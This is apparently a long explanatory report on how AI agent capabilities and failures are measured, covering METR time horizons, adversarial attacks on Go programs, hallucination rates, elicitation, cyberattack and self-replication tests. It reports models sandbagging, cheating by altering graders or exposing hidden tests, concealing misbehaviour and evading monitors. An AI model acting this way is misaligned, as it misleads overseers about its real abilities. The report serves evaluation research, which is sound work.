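Gus Hamilton, who reanalysed METR's data, found the likely reason for the discrepancy. For every model, the chance of a ruinous mistake per minute was higher early in a task than later on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and worse on short ones. One can see how much the assumption matters by drawing three curves through the same 27-hour point:

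| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve, with the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Hazard that falls at about the rate Hamilton found | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |

The three estimates of the 80% horizon differ by at most a factor of about two, while the estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 17. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than his own, but not by enough to show which curve is right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore has to test the agent on the short tasks it plans to delegate, because it cannot calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon.

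### How well does length predict failure?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. METR says agents fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

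Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 26 models and 228 tasks, a model's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time. This would happen about 60% of the time if each run were an independent draw with a probability of success given by the task's length.

Retrying is less useful when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Suppose an agent always completes a third of its tasks, never completes another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. It would complete about 50% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and about 67% with ten. If it had an even chance on every task, it would complete 99.9% with ten attempts. But a user can learn to avoid repeated failures if she can tell which tasks the agent never completes. She can't tell from task length here, since all of GPT-5's tasks were about equally long.

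Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems, based on the models' results and the difficulty suggested by how long the task takes humans. They then plotted this difficulty against human time. Longer tasks were clearly harder over the whole range, but difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so a model that could do three-minute tasks could nearly do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much bigger improvement. They see no particular reason to expect a straight line beyond the current tasks either, so a further doubling of task length at 27 hours might reflect a bigger or smaller improvement than the last doubling.

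The human times are also somewhat uncertain, because how long a task takes depends a good deal on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix real issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

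The largest doubt is about ordinary work, which rarely comes with clear instructions and an automatic score. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on work its researchers had delegated to agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

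*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI estimate is shorter than even the company's own 46% success rate would suggest. If the typical task in that range takes three hours, a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes rather than 16, so the agents evidently fail on many short jobs too.

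Naam's ratios are rougher than they look because he estimated the models' time horizons from their scores on an index of many benchmarks instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. He also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. An agent cannot reach 80% success if more than a fifth of its tasks are impossible. Still, a manager choosing what to delegate would be wiser to start from the success rates on real work than from the 27-hour figure.

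### Rating tasks by the abilities they need

Two tasks of equal length may need different abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore rate each task on 18 scales, including attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A written rubric describes the levels of each scale, from 0 for a task that does not need the ability to 5 or more for one that needs a great deal of it.

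The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 63 existing tasks, then compared the ratings with the results of 15 models. A model's score on each of the 18 scales is the level of demand at which it has about a 50% chance of success, and the set of scores is its ability profile. The time horizon uses the same idea with a single scale.

Suppose a model scores 4 for quantitative reasoning and 2 for medical knowledge. Working out how many tablets a patient needs for a two-week course takes level-2 reasoning and hardly any medical knowledge. Choosing the safer of two drugs for a patient with a rare liver disease takes level-2 reasoning and level-5 medical knowledge. The model's profile would predict success on the first task and failure on the second, even if a pharmacist needed a minute for each.

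To make such predictions, the researchers trained a separate program on the demand levels and the models' past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that it had not seen in training. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, reported that it was about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a program that always predicts success is 80% accurate but never predicts a failure.

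The ratings can also show what a benchmark actually tests. One set of civil-service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but the ratings showed that the questions also require specialist knowledge. A model that fails them may reason well but lack that knowledge, and its developer would need to know this before trying to fix it.

Ability profiles have been tried mainly on questions with a single answer, whereas an agent's run contains many decisions with different demands. The ratings also depend on how one model interprets the rubrics. Both approaches describe what is generally hard, so they cannot be used to predict when a system will fail a task that should be easy on every scale.

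### Do failures fall where people expect?

People who see someone solve a hard problem usually trust that person with an easier one. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same inference works for language models. The study used five kinds of question, including addition, anagrams and science questions, whose difficulty could be graded by human standards. The models came from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and varied in size and in how much they had been trained to follow instructions.

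On average, the models did better on questions that people found easier, as people expected. But even the strongest models made some errors on easy questions, and much of the improvement from one model to the next came on hard ones. The researchers found no level of difficulty below which either the models made no errors or people checking the answers would notice them. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct.

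Larger and better-trained models also avoided fewer questions. Later models often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones had declined to answer or replied with something irrelevant. A person supervising a model who assumes that easy questions are safe will check only the hard ones, and will miss wrong answers to the easy ones.

The study's newest models date from 2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. But newer models still fail on tasks that their successes suggest they could do. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no earlier public model had solved. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. A manager would expect a person who could solve such hard software tasks to follow nuanced instructions and choose good measures.

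Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In November METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and Faisal reports that none of the evaluations was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar".

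These newer results suggest that people can expect more trouble on tasks where the answer can't be checked automatically. This rule differs from "hard tasks fail and easy ones succeed", and it probably reflects how developers train models, since training works best when a program can score the result. The rule has exceptions, including the next case, a board game, which a computer can score perfectly.

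### The Go programs that amateurs can beat

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. KataGo, one of the strongest, would win almost every game against a professional, so its average win rate could hardly improve.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was not good at Go and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

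The attacker's main strategy is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo evidently misjudges the danger to a ring-shaped group and reacts too late to save it. A human player of moderate strength would notice the threat in time. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

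KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained one version of the program against a series of new attackers and gave another a different kind of network. Each defence helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the version trained against a series of attackers, and 78% against the one with the new network. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

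KataGo's results against professionals did not reveal this weakness, because professionals play good moves, which rarely lead to such a ring. But it comes up in nearly every game once an opponent looks for it. An evaluator who estimates a failure's frequency from ordinary use therefore has to ask whether anyone would gain by causing that failure deliberately. If so, the ordinary frequency is close to irrelevant, and the evaluator should pay someone to attack the system before it is in use. The later results also show that fixing the examples an attacker found may leave the weakness in place.

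### Guessing and admitting a gap

A user does not need to predict where a system will fail if the system declines to answer the questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

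The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, but that probably does not explain such large differences.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. Suppose each answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. If the first answers 59% of the remaining 40 incorrectly, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times. If the second answers 4% of them incorrectly, it gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times. The first model is then right on 72% of the questions it answers, and the second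 on 97%.

When a model doesn't know something, admitting it is usually a more recoverable failure than giving a confident wrong answer. A nurse who asks about a dose and gets "I don't know" looks it up. If she gets a confident wrong number, she has no reason to check, and the mistake reaches the patient unless someone else notices it. Admitting a gap can still do harm when there is nobody else to ask or no time to ask, and a model that declines to answer too often is useless.

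The hallucination rate is also incomplete, because it leaves out how many questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 59% of the rest incorrectly gives about 12 wrong answers, as does one that answers 40 correctly and 20% of the rest incorrectly. A buyer needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate to work out how often a model will give her a wrong answer.

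Whether a model should guess depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer scores 1 point, admitting not knowing scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −c, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). A test that reports accuracy alone sets c to zero, so a model maximizes its score by always guessing. AA-Omniscience's main index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about a drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure, and its stated confidence has to be accurate enough to apply that threshold.

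## Does failing a dangerous task show that a model is harmless?

Suppose evaluators ask a model ten times to break into a simulated company network, and it fails every time. They would like to conclude that nobody could use the model to break into a real network. To get there, they have to assume several things:

- The model failed because it lacked the ability, not because of a software bug or because it refused.
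- Nobody else could make it succeed with better tools, better instructions or further training.
- Ten attempts are enough to tell a model that never succeeds from one that rarely does.
- The model was trying to succeed.
- The version they tested is as capable as the one people will use.

Treating a failure as evidence that a model is harmless relies on several assumptions, any of which can be false. One is that the tested version is as capable as the final one. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the final version of Claude Mythos Preview was substantially more capable than the one AISI first tested. A success needs much less support, because a model that has genuinely broken into a system once is able to do it.

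Evaluators address the first two assumptions through elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. They may rewrite its instructions, train it further or improve its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. METR recommends doing this even if a company plans to release the model as it is. A thief could modify the model, and thousands of users will try prompts and tools that the evaluators never thought of. A company could also have adjusted its model to fail the tasks in the test, which is less likely to work if the evaluators try hard to make the model succeed.

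### Which failed runs count?

In guidelines from March 2024, METR proposed sorting failed runs by how easily someone could fix what went wrong.

| Kind of failure | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixable (METR's word is "spurious") | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success |
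| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but count it as a failure if it happens in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treat it as fixable, or work on it in the practice tasks and count what remains as failures |

METR classifies refusals as fixable because a little more training would probably remove them. A refusal may stop an ordinary user, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The careful agent's failure is a tradeoff because telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others.

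METR suggests recognizing a fixable failure by asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. One sentence in the instructions may be enough to correct a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but a model that underestimates some tasks and overestimates others probably lacks judgement.

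METR warned that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the categories were natural or behaved as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Later in 2024, METR applied the categories to 152 failed runs by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each run, and METR classified 78 (51%) as fixable, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. About half of the failures were therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o could not do the task.

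METR also tried to fix one kind of mistake, in which the agent jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. METR took ten such runs, rewound each to the bad step, and sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake. The agent then succeeded in four of the ten. In three of the other six, it got stuck repeating the same action. Some of the four might have succeeded on a second try anyway, and METR had chosen a mistake it expected to be easy to fix. Even so, most of the runs still failed, often because the agent went on to make another mistake.

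### How METR's practice has changed

When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini later that year, the two models did no better than the best public model it had already tested. METR knew that the models' scores were too low, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", because a small amount of work on the scaffold had improved the agents substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

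For GPT-5 in 2025, METR added two kinds of evidence. An AI system checked the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about things METR could not observe. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes both as increasing its confidence in the results. METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these statements.

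METR still read failed runs, but now mainly to find faulty tasks. It identified seven that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Removing them raised the model's 50% time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. METR called the procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. It would have missed a faulty task that gave the model an undeserved success.

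The choice of scaffold mattered more. When METR ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, its estimated horizon was less than an hour. The task sets were not identical, and METR suspected that Codex was designed for a different style of work. But an evaluator who used only Codex, assuming the developer's scaffold was best, would have underestimated the model's horizon by more than half.

Fixable failures have remained common elsewhere. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faults in tool use from a review of 6,390 records of test runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from several organizations. In some benchmarks, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and a scoring bug in one of METR's task sets led METR to underestimate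 Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

A model can also fail a dangerous task that it could complete if it were allowed to process more text. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that cybersecurity agents keep improving as evaluators let them process ten or a hundred times as much text. By contrast, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little on METR's software tasks beyond about a sixth of its budget, so a limit that is generous for one kind of work may be too small for another.

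### How much does it help to try again?

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts will usually look incapable in a short test, because the probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. But if someone makes 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

Evaluators would need far more attempts than the attacker to rule this out. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding only if the success rate per attempt is below about one in 1,950. By the rule of three, showing that takes roughly 5,800 failures in a row. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the 32-step attack.

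Small differences near zero therefore matter most. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 52%, an attacker with 100 attempts hardly benefits, but a rise from 0% to 2% increases the attacker's chance of at least one success from zero to 87%. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that how much a benchmark score rises can be a poor guide to how much ability has improved.

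The 87% can also be much too high, because it assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a model can always break into 2 company networks out of 100 and never into the other 98. Its average success rate is 2%, but 100 attempts on one company are no more likely to succeed than one. Nguyen and Fithian found that models do tend to get the same result each time they try the same task. This protects a particular target more than it protects the public, because an attacker who doesn't care which company is the victim can try a different one each time.

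Attempts also take time and money. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average to succeed once. Those attempts would take about four hours if each needs five minutes of computer time, but nearly two years if each needs two weeks in a laboratory.

The table gives the chance of success within 100 attempts if each failed attempt also risks getting the attacker caught and stopped for good.

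| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

Finally, the attacker has to recognize a success. Someone who breaks into a computer knows right away that it worked, but someone who collects 100 different answers to a technical question, two of them right, is not much better off unless she can tell which two are right.

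All of these except the first depend on whether the attacker can recover from failure. Recoverable failures are better when a company deploys an AI system, but when someone misuses a model, easier recovery makes the model more dangerous at any given success rate. Defenders can therefore reduce the danger without changing the model, for instance by locking an account after a few wrong passwords or cutting off a customer whose requests set off alarms. These measures don't help much against someone who has downloaded a model and can practise in private.

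### An inability that disappeared with a better scaffold

In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published *The Offensive Frontier*, a test of 18 American and Chinese models. Each model had to break into a realistic, defended company network. It issued commands one at a time with no scaffold, because the firm wanted to isolate the model's own ability. Booz Allen scored the models by their actions, as recorded in the network's logs.

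Four models gained full control of the network in at least some attempts. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos did so without starting with a stolen login, and the firm counted it as the only model able to carry out a whole attack. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th and got no further than entering the network.

Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet a scaffold built for attacks, and its performance "rivaled" that of Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, reported that the firm itself considers the ranking the wrong lesson to draw from the test. Anyone who had relied on the ranking would have put Sonnet among the least worrying models, even though a user could add the scaffold it lacked. Booz Allen does not know how far the open-weight and Chinese models would get with scaffolds designed for them.

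Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* mentions that the firm has added to its line of AI security products and claims its countermeasures cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95% in testing. The most important finding also concerns one model and is described with a vague word, "rivaled." Someone with no products to sell should repeat the experiment. But the direction of the result is believable, since METR also saw a model's measured ability change severalfold with the scaffold.

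The test also shows why evaluators should record refusals separately from failures. One of OpenAI's general models refused a task that required stealth, while a version adapted for cybersecurity work carried it out. By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, and three had reached the top level, up from one. The index also marked the models that refused to attack, so that readers would not mistake them for models that had tried and failed.

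### Failing on purpose

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalized for doing too well. o3 may have misunderstood what its users wanted rather than pursued its own aim, but either way an evaluator would have underestimated its knowledge of physics.

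Some patterns of failure should make an evaluator suspicious. A model that is simply weak fails more often as tasks get harder, so METR treats frequent failure on easy tasks as a sign that something is wrong with the elicitation. It would also be odd if a model did well on harmless tasks but badly on dangerous ones that need the same skills, or if its score fell when it was told in its instructions that a high score would delay its release.

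A model that scores far below chance probably knows many of the right answers and is avoiding them. If it were guessing on 100 questions with four options each, it would get about 25 right, and would get 10 or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tests. But checks like this would miss a model that failed the hard dangerous tasks at a plausible rate and passed the easy ones, because it would look just like a weaker model.

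METR has therefore looked for evidence in models' written reasoning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had an AI monitor read 51 records of test runs and checked another 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. In earlier tests, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it does equally well on real ones, the model could still be sandbagging in about 7% of runs even though the monitor found no cases in 51 records. Real examples may be harder to catch, because a model that hides its ability might hide its reasoning too.

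METR concluded that it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance, but thought it unlikely, mainly because the model's results fitted the trend from earlier models and OpenAI's own expectations. This argument works only if the earlier models were not deliberately underperforming too, and it would miss a model that hid one dangerous skill but otherwise performed normally.

Evaluators can test their methods on a known case of hidden ability. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest training a model to act less capable than it is unless it sees a password, then checking whether the evaluation still finds its full ability. METR did not consider this test a firm requirement.

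Fewer signs of misbehaviour may not be good news. METR (2026), in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a company that misses such behaviour might release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, monitoring or limits on access.

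### When the score is too high

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with an ability it didn't show. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to a test online, copied a fix from a later version of the code, or altered the grading program to report success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used an AI system to search its records, found leaked test data in one agent's scaffold, and excluded that scaffold's results.

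GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
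| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The choice of how to count cheating runs had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where counting 14 of them as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model does the assigned work. But GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by using exploits that revealed a hidden set of tests. An evaluator interested in hacking ability should keep a record of those runs, because the model showed some of that ability while failing the task.

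Generous rescoring can also inflate a score. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 31 of its 60 failures look fixable. If evaluators count all 31 as successes, as METR's guidelines allow, the score rises to 71%. If they instead fix the mistakes and rerun those tasks, and four in ten succeed, as in METR's experiment with GPT-4o, the score is about 52%. Rerunning takes more work but credits the agent only with tasks it completes. METR acknowledges that misclassified failures can make its estimates too high or too low.

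A model may also have memorized a solution during training. METR recommends excluding a task for this reason only if there is specific evidence of memorization, such as long passages copied word for word or a high score despite obviously poor understanding. An unusually good result is not enough. METR is stricter about discarding successes than failures because a company that wanted its model to look harmless could declare every worrying success a fluke.

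In a dangerous-capability test, a score that is too high usually does less harm than one that is too low, because removing unnecessary safeguards is easier than undoing an attack. But evaluators who excuse every failure will find every model dangerous, so their results won't help anyone decide which models need safeguards.

### Why it is getting harder to show that a model can't do something

METR designed its 2024 tasks to be easier than the dangerous activities it was worried about, such as an AI agent surviving and spreading on its own. A model that failed the easier tasks would presumably fail at the dangerous activities too. Passing the tasks removed this reason for thinking a model was safe, but did not show that it was dangerous.

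The best models now pass most such tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Even in the enlarged set of 228, only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. When a model fails so few tasks, the results set hardly any upper limit on how capable it could be. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A company deciding what work to delegate can use the lower limit of 5.3 hours, but someone who needs to show that the model is not dangerous has to use the upper limit of 66.

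Forecasts add little safety margin. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's models would, in the worst case, have a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The forecast did not cover other companies' models, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 almost reached that worst case in February 2026.

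Harder tests are possible. Kinniment and colleagues introduced some, but the title of their November 2026 report still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will outgrow a set of tasks that reaches four times the best model's current horizon in about seven months, and building the tasks will take up some of that time.

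METR has begun to rely on other evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These risks depend on a company's precautions as well as on what its models can do. When METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable, it instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

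Harder tasks would make such judgements firmer, but only while models lack the dangerous abilities. Once a model has one, an accurate test will detect it, and any argument for releasing the model will have to be based on something other than its failures.

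## Can one missing step keep a model from being dangerous?

Yes, but only if the harmful project cannot succeed without that step and nobody else supplies it. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. Model P succeeds 90% of the time at nine of them and never at the tenth. Model Q succeeds 70% of the time at every step. If the steps are independent, each model's chance of finishing is the product of its success rates.

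| | Average over the ten steps | Finishes alone | Finishes if a person does its worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 81% | 0% | 39% (0.9⁹) |
| Model Q | 70% | 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) | 4.0% (0.7⁹) |

P has the higher average but is safer than Q if it has to act alone. If someone can do the missing step for it, P finishes almost ten times as often as Q. An evaluator therefore can't say which model is more dangerous without saying who would use it.

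P's safety is also fragile. If its next version manages the tenth step once in ten tries, its average rises by only one point, to 82%, but it completes all ten steps 3.9% of the time, more often than Q. A ten-point improvement at any other step would have left its completion rate at zero.

The evaluator also has to be sure that P's true success rate at the tenth step is zero. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a rate as high as 26%, and P would then finish 10% of the time. As with any failed test, the cause might also be something easily fixed.

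### Who can supply the missing step?

If the worry is that a model will act on its own, nobody is there to help it with a missing step, so P's zero counts in full. OpenAI addresses this case by defining its highest level of cyber capability, "Critical", by what a model can do without human intervention or with only a high-level goal.

Whether one missing step prevents misuse depends on what the user can already do or buy. In Booz Allen's test of attacks on a company network, three of the four models that took full control had started with a stolen login. Criminals trade stolen logins, which means many of them already have a way to get one.

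Attackers are already combining their own skills with those of models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools that offered only what a typical attacker could already get, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A test of whether a model can finish an attack alone would not have measured these effects.

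A step that stops a novice may be routine for an expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions than those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. An expert can write such instructions in several hours without help, so a model saves her some time but does not remove a barrier. A novice with feasible instructions would still have to carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

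In an example from the same report, an expert gains more than a novice. Models could find the components of a genetic design in online databases but struggled to produce a complete design, for instance because they put the components in the wrong order. A trained biologist can correct the order and use the rest of the model's work, whereas a novice may not notice the mistake.

### Looking for the expensive stages of a cyberattack

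An attacker with skilled staff can usually do every step, but some steps take far longer than others. Suppose nine steps of an attack take two hours each and the tenth takes 400, for a total of 418 hours. A model that halves the time for the nine short steps saves 2% of the total. A model that shortens only the long step, by 90%, saves 86%. The second model would score lower than the first on a test that gave each step equal weight.

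Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, built Google DeepMind's evaluation of cyber risk around this idea. They argue that the main danger is that AI will make the stages that have kept complex attacks out of most people's reach much cheaper. They call such a stage a bottleneck. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose representative attacks. The researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and settled on seven common types.
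2. Find the bottlenecks. They used detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.
3. Choose tests that target the bottlenecks. They used 50 challenges that the supplier had never published, so that a model could not have memorized the solutions.
4. Run the tests and estimate how much cheaper the model would make each stage.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% at developing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough abilities.

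Gemini was more like a weak version of Q than like P, since none of its rates on the four skills was zero. The rates are imprecise, because dividing 50 challenges among four skills leaves few for each. Some of the failures are also weak evidence of what the model could have done with better elicitation, because it was allowed only 30 commands per challenge and often made simple errors in typing them or repeated small variations of a failing plan.

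Rodriguez and colleagues' most useful finding may be that other evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, where Gemini did worst, and had paid little attention to avoiding detection, where it did best. An evaluator who tested only exploitation would have missed that the model could already help attackers avoid detection. However, the published scores are mostly success rates, which do not show how much time or money an attacker would save.

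Later models have done much better on tests of the same skills. In September 2026 the security firm Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the newer model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. These covered the same three types of task that DeepMind had used: evasion, vulnerabilities and attacks on simulated networks. The challenges themselves were different, though, and counting a challenge as solved after one success is generous.

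Irregular also tested both models on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict the models' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. So although the bottom row looks like a missing ability, it is difficult to guess how far either model was from solving an elite challenge.

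### Splitting self-replication into parts

AISI's RepliBench (2025) applies the same approach to self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there. To do this in the real world, a model would have to complete a series of steps without anyone noticing. RepliBench tests simplified versions of these steps separately. The early steps include obtaining money and computing power, and the later ones include copying the model onto the new computers and keeping access to them.

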